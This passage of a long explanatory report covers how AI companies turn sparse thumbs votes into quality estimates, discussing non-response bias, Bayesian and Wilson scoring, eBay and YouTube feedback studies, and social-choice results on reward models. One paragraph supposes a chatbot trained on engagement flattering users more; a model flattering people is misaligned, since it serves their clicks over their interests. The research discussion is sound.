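| Bayesian model, separate rates for each topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Bayesian model, separate rates for each topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

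Weighting by topic did little to reduce the bias because most of it arose within topics. The informed model did better because its priors supplied the missing information about how often users vote on good and bad answers. It assumed that users vote on roughly 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to vote on bad ones, with wide uncertainty around both figures. It assumed nothing about how many answers were good.

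The informed model's interval is 34 points wide, too wide for a company to tell a mediocre product from a decent one. But the narrow intervals are worse, because they can miss the true value entirely. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, the informed model's interval always contained the true value, while the interval from the model with equal voting rates was typically only 6 points wide and never did. That model also predicted the votes almost as well as the informed one, so a company that checked only how well a model fit its votes would have no reason to reject it.

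The test favoured the informed model. The researchers say they calibrated its 7% prior on the simulator, and it exactly matches the simulator's average voting rate for good answers. When they removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied voters, leaving only differences between topics, the informed model missed by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that was no longer there. Weighting by topic missed by 0.2 points and the plain average by 2.5.

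There are other reasons for caution. The votes were simulated, and they arrived on 16.7% of answers, far above the rates in real products that don't ask for feedback. GPT-4's judgements were treated as the truth, but language models have biases as judges, such as favouring long answers. Discarding prompts that fitted no topic removed 9,768 of the 20,000 answers, and a chatbot may well handle unusual requests worst. The paper also cites a real deployment where quality estimated from the votes was 34% and the true figure was 83%, but the source for those figures is an earlier technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote.

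A company would also need priors for its own product. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the dashboard by doubling the thumbs-up rate to get r₊ and dividing thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the ratio between the voting rates. For the dashboard at the start of this section, this gives an r₊ of 1.6% and a ratio of 1.25, and the formula then returns a q of 50%. It would return 50% for any dashboard, because the shortcut assumes that half of all answers are good.

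The priors have to come from evidence about how users vote, such as a set of conversations in which the company already knows whether people were satisfied. They deny that this is circular, on the grounds that their priors are wide enough to fit the ratios produced by any q between 30% and 70%, but each of those ratios is just a possible value of q in another form.

### What silence can reveal

In some settings, unhappy users are more likely than happy ones to stay silent, the opposite of what the informed priors assume. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, 537 of which had been rated by customers. They had GPT-4.1 read every transcript and estimate the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The estimates averaged 3.62 for rated conversations and 2.91 for unrated ones.

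The model's scores correlated fairly well with customers' own ratings (0.65). In the 83 chats where the two differed by at least two points, the model often gave high scores to an assistant that was polite and fluent but hadn't done what the customer wanted. It also marked down chats that ended without a solution, even when the customer was happy to have been passed to someone who could help.

Nobody could check the scores for silent customers, so the method assumes that the same words mean the same thing whether or not a customer leaves a rating. Most ratings came from chat, while the silent group included phone calls, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose software they used. Still, a company that applied the Cisco priors here would have raised its estimate of satisfaction when it probably needed to lower it.

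eBay's researchers found a way to make use of silence without reading any text. The economists Chris Nosko and Steve Tadelis, whose work Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes, noticed that almost every seller had a near-perfect rating. Of 44 million US transactions in October 2011, only 0.39% had negative feedback, although buyers opened a formal dispute over 1%. Buyers who complained publicly risked harassment or even a lawsuit from the seller, so many said nothing.

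Nosko and Tadelis proposed the *effective percent positive*, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those the buyer didn't rate. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one has made 120 sales and the other 150. eBay's ordinary score is 99% for both. The effective score is 82.5% for the first seller and 66% for the second, because more of the second seller's buyers left no rating.

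Data from eBay gave good evidence that this silence meant dissatisfaction. Among about a million buyers, the effective score was better than other measures of reputation at predicting who would return to the site. When eBay ranked sellers with higher effective scores further up some buyers' search results, those buyers were more likely to come back than a control group. Buyers never saw the score, and Digitopoly warns that if sellers knew about it, they might pester customers for praise.

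For a chatbot, the effective percent positive equals q·r₊, which is 0.8% in the example. That figure doesn't measure how good the product is. It could help compare two versions only if satisfied users vote equally often on both.

Silence is also weaker evidence in a private chat, where nobody retaliates against a thumbs-down. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that people often copy a factual answer they like into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A company that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore penalise casual conversation.

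Some silent users are about to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *voice* (complaining) from *exit* (going elsewhere). eBay buyers who never returned were less likely than others to have left feedback, so eBay often didn't hear from the buyers with the most to complain about. A chatbot company can check for the same pattern by comparing how often voters and silent users come back, although some people leave because they have finished what they came to do.

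### Estimating under-reporting from duplicates

Another approach works for faults that several people encounter. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) examines how quickly New Yorkers report fallen trees and similar problems. A neighbourhood with few reports might have few problems, or its residents might not report them. The paper proves that nobody can tell which explanation is right from the number of reported incidents alone.

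The researchers use duplicate reports to estimate the reporting rate. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is there, so the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how often people report a problem that exists. The researchers divide the total number of further reports by the total time during which people could have made them.

Suppose a city tracks 100 reported fallen trees for ten days each and receives 200 more reports about them. That is 0.2 reports per tree per day, so a newly fallen tree waits five days on average for its first report. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, about 14% of trees that lie there for ten days are never reported, which lets the city estimate how many fallen trees it hasn't heard about.

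In New York, the estimated time before someone reported a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more graduates tended to report faster. Estimates from the same method also differed substantially between neighbourhoods in Chicago.

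Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could also be used for software bugs. For an AI product, the equivalent would be a fault that affects many people separately, such as a bad update or a wrong answer to a common question. The company would have to recognise which complaints concern the same fault, and the complaints would have to be independent. They stop being independent once people read about the fault on social media. The method can't help with a mistake in a single private conversation, because only one person can report it.

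Even without estimating reporting rates, a company can sometimes tell that one group gets bad answers more often than average. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose Spanish speakers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of its thumbs-down votes, which is 1.75 times their share. If they send at most 25% more reports per bad answer than the average user, they get bad answers at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The 25% limit is an assumption, but it is easier to defend than an exact reporting rate, and anyone who doubts it can check whether the conclusion holds with a higher limit.

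### Asking users at random

The most direct remedy is for the company to pick answers at random, say one in a thousand, and ask the user whether each was satisfactory. Satisfied and dissatisfied users are then equally likely to be asked. If everyone replied, 400 replies would be enough to estimate q to within about 4 points, whereas the estimate from the 180,000 voluntary votes was off by 36 points.

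A company can also use random questions to correct the voluntary votes. Suppose the responses show that 80% of answers satisfy the user, while 0.8% of all answers get a thumbs-up and 1.0% get a thumbs-down. The company can then work out that satisfied users vote 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5% of the time. It can use these rates to correct the daily votes, and ask a new random sample whenever it changes the buttons or the model. Schnabel and colleagues used the random song ratings in the same way. Each user would rarely see the question, so this would also be less annoying than a request after every answer.

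Not everyone will reply, so the original bias returns in a weaker form. Suppose the company asks 1,000 users, 800 of whom are satisfied. If a quarter of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied ones reply, the company receives 200 positive answers and 100 negative ones and concludes that 67% are satisfied. This estimate is 13 points too low because dissatisfied users were still twice as likely to respond, compared with five times as likely in the original ratings.

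The range of possible values for q is as wide as the share of people who didn't reply. Here 700 people were silent, so q could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. If 90% of users had replied, the range would be only 10 points wide. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on getting replies from a few hundred people than on sending the question to thousands who will ignore it.

Adjusting the results afterwards doesn't reliably solve the problem. The federal survey went to every eligible employee, but Auerbach concluded that its results were still more than ten points off after post-stratification. The election poll in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* kept its non-response bias even though the pollsters matched their sample to the population.

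A company also can't work out one correction and apply it to every question. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs and colleagues (2026) estimated how people's willingness to respond was related to their answers, using their opinion of the interview as a clue to their willingness. The correction was large for a question about life satisfaction but small for one about whether things had got worse. A company that knows how non-response distorts ratings of its chatbot's tone therefore can't assume the same distortion in ratings of accuracy.

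The timing of the question matters too. If it appears at the end of a conversation, people who gave up halfway will never see it. The company can avoid this by asking about randomly chosen answers as soon as the chatbot writes them, but people then have to judge advice before they have tried it. For example, a baker will probably say she is happy with a scaled-up recipe if she is asked before she has tasted the bread.

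## How should a handful of votes become a score?

Suppose a chatbot has two new tools. A recipe tool has received 3 thumbs-up and no thumbs-down, while an email tool has received 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. The aggregation rule determines which tool looks better. In the table, u is the number of thumbs-up, d is the number of thumbs-down, n is their total, and p is the share of votes that are thumbs-up.

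| Rule | Formula | Recipe tool (3 up, 0 down) | Email tool (90 up, 10 down) | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net votes | u − d | 3 | 80 | A top score from one or two lucky votes |
| Share positive | u/n | 1.00 | 0.90 | A top score from heavy use alone |
| Wilson lower bound (z = 1.96) | (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) | 0.44 | 0.83 | Trusting a high share based on few votes |
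| Bayesian average, uniform prior | (u + 1)/(n + 2) | 0.80 | 0.89 | Extreme scores from few votes |

Only the share of positive votes ranks the recipe tool first. Net votes (positive minus negative) rank the email tool first, mainly because more people voted on it. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) gives an example where ranking by net votes goes wrong. An item with 600 positive and 400 negative votes has a net score of 200, while one with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative votes has a net score of 1,000, even though 60% of voters liked the first item and 55% liked the second.

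Miller recommends the *Wilson lower bound*, which Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. It is the lowest true approval rate reasonably compatible with the votes. If the true rate is q, the share of positive votes among n votes usually falls within 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/n) of q. The lower bound is the smallest q for which the observed share is within that distance. When every vote is positive, the formula simplifies to n/(n + 1.96²), which for the recipe tool is 3/(3 + 3.84), or 0.44. The approximation is rough for so few votes, and an exact calculation gives 0.29, but the email tool still comes first.

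A *Bayesian average* adds imaginary votes to the real ones. The uniform prior, which treats every approval rate as equally likely before any votes arrive, amounts to adding one imaginary thumbs-up and one imaginary thumbs-down. A company that knows its features usually get 80% approval could add 20 imaginary votes, 16 of them positive. With u positive votes out of n real ones, C imaginary votes and an expected positive share of m, the score is (u + C·m)/(n + C). *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) replaces the earlier recommendation with the Bayesian approach because the latter is more flexible.

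The two methods differ in how much evidence they require. If every vote were a thumbs-up, the recipe tool would overtake the email tool after 8 votes on the Bayesian average and after 19 on the Wilson bound. For a model version with 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, the choice hardly matters, since the Bayesian average is 0.900 and the Wilson bound is 0.894.

A low Wilson score can mean that an item is bad or merely that it is new. A calendar tool with 55 thumbs-up and 45 thumbs-down scores 0.45, just above the recipe tool's 0.44. A company that reviewed its lowest-scoring features first would therefore review the recipe tool, which has no thumbs-down, before the calendar tool, which almost half of voters disliked. To find faults, the company should instead calculate the lower bound on the share of *negative* votes, which is 0 for the recipe tool and 0.36 for the calendar tool.

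These formulas account for chance but not for selection bias. For some lists, Miller suggests dividing positive votes by views or purchases to account for users who don't vote, much as eBay's effective percent positive does. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, a forum reply to Miller, suggests counting only users who scrolled far enough to read the item.

### Mean or median?

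With thumbs votes, the median only shows which side has the majority, so it is "up" for both the recipe tool and the email tool. On a five-star scale, the median is more informative, and it is harder to manipulate because a few extreme ratings can't move it far. But it can hide a large unhappy minority. If 51 people give a feature five stars and 49 give it one, the median is 5 and the mean is 3.04. The mean is usually better for finding faults.

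Neither the mean nor the median shows how divided users are. Ten three-star ratings have a mean and median of 3, and so do ten ratings split evenly between one and five stars. *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, on Miller's website, gives a lower bound on an item's average rating. It adds one imaginary rating at each star level, takes the mean and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With a margin of 1.65 standard errors, the unanimous item scores 2.66 and the divided one 2.25. This gap shrinks as votes accumulate, because the formula penalises uncertainty about the average rather than disagreement itself. A company that cares about disagreement has to look at the whole distribution, or use a method such as bridging that considers who disagrees.

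### Old votes and frequent voters

An AI product can change overnight, which makes old votes misleading. Suppose all 90 of the email tool's thumbs-up are four weeks old, and the 10 thumbs-down arrived today, just after an update. The share positive is still 90%. To discount old votes, the company can give each vote a weight of

2^(−age / half-life)

and divide the total weight of the thumbs-up by the total weight of all votes. With a half-life of one week, each old thumbs-up counts as one sixteenth of a vote, and the score falls to 36%.

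However, the score now rests on the equivalent of about 16 votes instead of 100, so chance affects it more. A longer half-life would make it steadier but slower to react. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes a simpler approach on a website where employers hire freelancers. The site displays a worker's average for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime average, presumably so that workers can't rely on an old reputation. An AI company can also restart the count whenever it releases a new version, if it knows which changes matter.

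Frequent voters cause another problem. Suppose that three enthusiasts each gave the email tool 30 thumbs-up, and ten other people each gave it one thumbs-down. The share positive is 90%, but 10 of the 13 voters disliked the tool. The company can cap the number of votes it counts from each person, or calculate each person's share of positive votes first and then average across people:

score = (sum of each voter's share positive) / (number of voters)

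This gives 23%. It also avoids treating thirty clicks from one enthusiast as thirty independent votes, which would be a mistake because the Wilson formula assumes independence.

The 90% describes rated answers, while the 23% describes the people who rate. If one accountant reports the same wrong total on 30 different days, averaging by person counts those 30 reports as one voter's opinion. A company could reasonably use the average by person to judge whether a feature is popular and the uncapped count to look for faults.

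Some people are also stricter than others. *Normalisation* corrects for this by subtracting each person's usual rating from their new one, so that a thumbs-down from someone who rarely complains counts for more. This works for people who rate hundreds of films, but it is less practical for chatbots because most users, like the programmers who used Cider Chat, vote too rarely to have a usual rating.

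### What should the company pool?

A single AI answer usually gets at most one vote, because the chatbot writes it for one person. With one vote, the Wilson lower bound is 0.21 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, so it adds no information beyond the vote itself. The main exceptions are outputs that many people see, such as an AI-written note under a public post. For everything else, the company has to pool votes on different answers by topic, feature or model version.

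Pooling can hide a failure that affects few users. In this invented example, each version of a chatbot receives 10,000 votes.

| Topic | Votes on each version | Thumbs-down, old version | Thumbs-down, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 6,000 | 600 (10%) | 540 (9%) |
| Writing | 3,000 | 300 (10%) | 270 (9%) |
| Medicine doses | 100 | 10 (10%) | 60 (60%) |
| Everything else | 900 | 90 (10%) | 81 (9%) |
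| **All topics** | **10,000** | **1,000 (10%)** | **951 (9.5%)** |

The new version looks slightly better overall, yet most votes on its answers about medicine doses are negative. More votes would not help if the company looked only at the bottom row. The vote count also doesn't reflect how much harm each error could do, so a wrong dose counts the same as a clumsy email. The freelancing website partly addresses this in its own field by weighting each rating by the value of the project. A chatbot company could give more weight to votes on medical answers, though it would have to decide how much more.

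Splitting the votes by topic makes chance a bigger problem. Suppose a company divides 1,000 votes evenly among 200 topics, five per topic, and the true thumbs-down rate is 10% in all of them. About 16 topics will have at least two thumbs-down by chance alone. Someone who investigated every topic with a thumbs-down rate of 40% or more would spend most of the week on topics that are no worse than the others.

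The Bayesian average is a compromise. The company can add 20 imaginary votes to each topic, two of them negative to match the usual 10% rate. A topic with two thumbs-down out of five then scores (2 + 2)/(5 + 20), or 16%, which is unremarkable. Medicine doses score (60 + 2)/(100 + 20), or 52%, and still stand out. Small topics stay close to the overall rate until they have enough votes to move away from it. But the company will be slow to notice a real fault in a topic that gets five votes a week.

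The groups also have to match the fault. If the new version fails only in Welsh, grouping votes by topic will scatter the failures across all the topics. The company could also split the votes by language, but each further division leaves fewer votes per group, and nobody can list every kind of failure in advance. Written comments help because three descriptions of the same error are better evidence than three unexplained clicks in the same category.

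### From stars to thumbs

The choice of scale also affects the score. In 2009 YouTube let viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and its blog post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of videos had five. According to eWeek, a YouTube manager put the figure at more than 90%, with most of the rest at one star. In *The Video Page Gets a Makeover*, Frumar and Kofman explained that viewers had only really used the top and bottom ratings, so the company was replacing the stars with "like" and "don't like". The new buttons reached all users in March 2010. YouTube lost little information in the change because viewers had rarely used the ratings in between.

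Netflix switched from stars to thumbs in 2017 for a different reason. Its announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, explains that many members misunderstood the stars. On shopping sites, stars contribute to a public average, but Netflix used them to personalise each member's suggestions. When it tested thumbs, the number of ratings tripled. Netflix attributes the increase to people recognising thumbs as a way to teach the system their tastes, but thumbs are also quicker to use, and the announcement doesn't separate the two effects. A thumbs-down on Netflix removes the title from the member's homepage, whereas someone who votes down a chatbot's answer often sees nothing change.

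Netflix also had doubts about what the stars measured. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes Todd Yellin, then a Netflix vice-president, on the gap between how people rated programmes and what they watched. A viewer might give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to an Adam Sandler film. Ratings may reflect what people admire rather than what they enjoy watching. iClarified's *Netflix Introduces 'Double Thumbs Up' Button* (2022) reports that Netflix added a the double thumbs-up as a third option that year because it had found that members' feelings could go beyond like or dislike.

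YouTube has since changed its scale again for Shorts, its short videos. In June 2026, a heart replaced the two thumbs (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube updates reaction options for Shorts*). Viewers who dislike a Short can open a menu and choose "Not interested", "Don't recommend this channel" or "Report". YouTube expects these options to give more detailed feedback, but each takes more effort than a thumbs-down. The dislike button remains on ordinary videos. In October 2026, viewers complained that it was disappearing, but YouTube had moved it into a menu only for creators viewing their own uploads (Schenck, 2026, *Put down your pitchforks*).

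Scoring is harder when users can give a heart but not a negative vote. If the recipe tool has 3 hearts and the email tool has 90, the company can't calculate a positive share for either without another total to divide by, such as the number of people who saw each answer. Meta's love reactions have the same limitation.

### When the same rating stops meaning the same thing

Filippas and colleagues studied a freelancing website where the share of contracts with a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The freelancers might have improved, or employers might have started rating the same work more generously, which the researchers call *reputation inflation*.

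To tell these explanations apart, the researchers used employers' private ratings, which the site at first showed to nobody else. Average private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose. The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The wording had become more positive, but the stars had risen much faster. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers attribute more than half of the overall increase to inflation.

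Their explanation is that employers don't want to hurt a worker's prospects or provoke an angry reply. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% still gave that worker at least four stars in public. As high ratings become normal, four stars begins to look like a warning, so a considerate employer gives five. After ten months, the site began publishing averages of the private ratings without identifying the raters. The private ratings started rising immediately, although the tone of written reviews changed little. Since workers couldn't tell who had marked them down, fear of retaliation can't explain the rise, which suggests that employers were being kind.

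Filippas and colleagues found rising scores in all five online marketplaces they examined. Chatbot ratings are probably less prone to inflation, because a thumbs-down is private and nobody loses work over it. The researchers' model predicts less inflation in impersonal settings, such as product reviews. Standards could even become stricter if users get used to better answers and start voting down ones they would once have liked.

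Either kind of drift makes a fixed threshold unreliable. On the freelancing site, four stars was above the average of 3.74 in early 2007 but far below the average of 4.85 in May 2016. A company can avoid some of this problem by comparing versions during the same week. It can also ask users to rate a fixed set of old answers every few months. Since the answers stay the same, a change in their scores means that users' standards have changed.

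### Votes that barely count

A company can collect votes, score them sensibly and still give them little influence. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for the non-profit Mozilla, tested whether this happens on YouTube. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of the site's own forms of negative feedback, chosen at random for each person. The researchers then used research assistants and a model trained to judge similarity to check whether YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

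| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls apply to a particular video or channel and aren't meant to block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. That is a fair point about what the buttons are for, though a viewer who rejects a video about someone eating silica gel probably doesn't want one about gummy antacids either. The study's volunteers also weren't a representative sample of YouTube's users.

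A more controlled experiment produced a very different figure for the "Not interested" button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tested ways to remove it from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. None of the methods significantly reduced recommendations on the topic beside a playing video.

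The automated accounts clicked persistently and did nothing that contradicted their clicks. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The 11% is therefore closer to the button's effect for ordinary people, while the 88% is closer to what it can achieve. In a survey of 300 American users by the same team, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed.

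Behaviour can also undo a vote later. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then either marked such videos "Not Interested" or skipped them. Both methods made the topic appear less often, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. But when the accounts stopped objecting and began watching those videos again, the topic returned to dominate many of their feeds, especially for cooking and fitness. TikTok can't easily tell whether such a viewer has changed their mind or given in to a habit they were trying to break. A chatbot company faces the same problem when it combines votes with behaviour. If it gives behaviour much more weight, a user who votes down flattery but keeps chatting after being flattered will probably get more of it.

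## Whose votes should count when users disagree?

Suppose a company lets its coding assistant edit files without asking first. For 60% of users, this saves a little time, a gain of 1 unit each. The other 40% have work overwritten and lose 3 units each. If everyone votes honestly, the change gets 60% approval and passes, but the average user loses 0.6 units, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

Everyone has voted here, and ten times as many votes would give the same result, so corrections for missing votes or small samples can't help. With these gains and losses, the change is worth making only if more than 75% of users approve. A company that sees only the votes can't tell that the threshold should be 75% instead of 50%.

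### What one click leaves out

A vote leaves out the user's circumstances as well as how much was at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these circumstances *hidden context* and gives the example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The company's model is given the question and the answer but not the student's income, so it can't learn to mention the grant only to those who need it.

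Votes also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. A seller who asks a chatbot for fifty fake reviews may rate the response highly, but the shoppers who read the reviews can't rate it at all. Reweighting users' votes can't account for the shoppers' interests.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Social choice theory* studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Most of its results about AI concern the *pairwise comparisons* between answers that companies use to train reward models. In the usual kind of reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, each answer gets a score, r, and the predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

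1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people disagree for reasons the training data doesn't record, this method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have limited data and must also score new answers, so they only approximate this ranking.

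With two options, the Borda count follows the majority, so it would approve the coding assistant's change. With three, it can overrule the majority merely because one option has a near-copy. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the company adds C, a slightly worse copy of B. Everyone prefers B to C, and the 60% still prefer A to both. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B comes first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models produce such near-copies all the time, because they can word the same answer in many ways.

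The Borda count ranks answers by average welfare if people disagree about every answer independently and to the same degree. It goes wrong when some answers are more divisive than others, as with the Pell Grant. It uses only where each person ranks an answer, so a rise from the middle to the top counts the same for someone who is mildly pleased as for someone whose education depends on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average-welfare ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If people could report how much they value each answer as a number, ordinary least-squares regression would recover that ranking.

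The Borda theorem doesn't apply to thumbs votes, because a person who clicks a thumb isn't comparing two answers. Thumbs votes also lose more information about the intensity of people's preferences than the Borda count, which at least reflects how high each person ranks an answer. A thumb records only whether the answer met that person's standard. One advantage of thumbs votes is that adding C doesn't change the approval rate of A or B if people's standards stay the same.

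One partial remedy is to train the reward model to predict a range of opinions instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public dataset in which some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a range and marked down divisive answers preferred it 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at picking helpful answers was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. But the disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from users with different needs, and marking down every divisive answer would also mark down the information about Pell Grants.

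### When training overrules everyone

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by *axioms*, conditions that they think any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two of them:

- *Unanimity* (also called Pareto optimality): if every voter prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

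They prove that common training methods, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both. The proof covers *linear* reward models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers and score it by a weighted sum of them. It assumes that every voter ranks all the answers and that some weighted sum can reproduce each voter's ranking, so the failure doesn't come from voters whose tastes are too complicated for the model.

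*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) briefly explains how the counterexample works. Voters disagree about several answers, and training chooses the weights that best fit this disagreement. Two of the answers are almost identical, but every voter prefers the same one of the two. Because they differ so little, ranking them in the wrong order barely increases the training loss, and the weights that best fit the larger disagreement happen to rank them that way.

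This shows that the failure can occur, but not how common it is. If the reward model could score each answer freely, Bradley–Terry would respect unanimity. But Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in reward models more flexible than linear ones. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, based on how many head-to-head majority votes each answer wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a trainable method that violates the axioms less often than Bradley–Terry, but making it efficient for many answers is still an open problem.

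Majority consistency deserves less weight than the other axiom. A system that overrules every one of its users is hard to defend, but following the majority can do harm, as it does in the case of the coding assistant's change.

The proof doesn't cover thumbs votes. If everyone gives A a thumbs-up and B a thumbs-down, a plain count can't put B first. But people may all prefer A to B and still give both a thumbs-up, and then the count is tied. A reward model trained on thumbs votes also has to fit many answers with one set of weights, so it could plausibly make the same kind of mistake.

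### How much welfare can a voting rule lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare users can lose under an alignment method. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average welfare any model could give users to the average welfare the method delivers. If the distortion is 2.5, users may get only 40% of the welfare they could have had.

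In the model, each person values every answer at between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. If β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. With the same β, a person whose values for the two answers differ by only 0.1 picks the one they value more 62% of the time.

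Comparisons can mislead when β is 5. For example, a fifth of users might value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.1. A then wins 99% of comparisons in the first group and 38% in the second, or almost exactly 50% overall. The comparisons show a tie, yet A gives users an average of 0.2 and B only 0.08. If the company breaks the tie in favour of B, its users get 40% of the welfare A would have given them.

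Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. Standard preference learning has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most on the order of β². *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival model when their answers are compared, achieves β/2, so no other method has a better worst case.

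These figures apply when training can change the model freely. In practice, companies keep the new model close to the old one. The distortion of standard preference learning can then grow exponentially with β, and if the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently, it may have no upper limit. Nash learning's distortion stays at about β/2. These are all worst cases, and a typical group of users may lose much less.

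None of these numbers applies to thumbs votes, which have no comparisons and no β, but thumbs votes have the same underlying problem. If the 60% who like the coding assistant's change gained only 0.001 units each, they would still outvote the 40% who lose 3 units each.

### Silence can carry information about intensity

Voluntary voting can sometimes do better than the full count assumed so far. Gölz and colleagues mention in passing a result by Caragiannis and Procaccia that explains why. In it, each person votes for one option with a probability equal to the value they place on it, so each option's vote total estimates its total value.

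Something similar could happen with a rating button. Suppose the coding assistant has 10,000 users, and their chance of voting is proportional to how much they gained or lost. If 1% of the 6,000 who gained 1 unit vote, and 3% of the 4,000 who lost 3 units do, the company gets 60 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down. The net score of −60 correctly shows that the change did more harm than good.

If the company weighted these votes to make up for the silent users, it would lose this information. Dividing the 60 positive votes by their 1% voting rate and the 120 negative votes by their 3% rate gives 6,000 satisfied users and 4,000 dissatisfied ones, which is 60% approval again. That figure correctly measures how many users like the change, but the company needed to know whether to keep the change.

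Real response rates are unlikely to match users' stakes this closely, because some users don't notice the harm and those who have lost the most may leave without voting.

The company could learn about intensity more reliably by asking a random sample of users how much time they gained or lost because of the new behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe other methods that researchers have proposed for comparisons. One is to collect two choices per person instead of one, which makes it possible, under fairly mild conditions, to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Another is to measure how long someone takes to choose, which can indicate how strong the preference is. Similarly, a company would have more information if it kept each user's votes together instead of storing only totals.

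Knowing how strongly users feel still doesn't settle which option is best. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 units to everyone with one worth 3 units to half of users and 1 unit to the rest. The averages are equal, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, is higher for the equal split because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Users who learn that strong feelings count for more have a reason to exaggerate.

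### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose an aggregation rule deliberately instead of inheriting one from their training method. They illustrate how much depends on it with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
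|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

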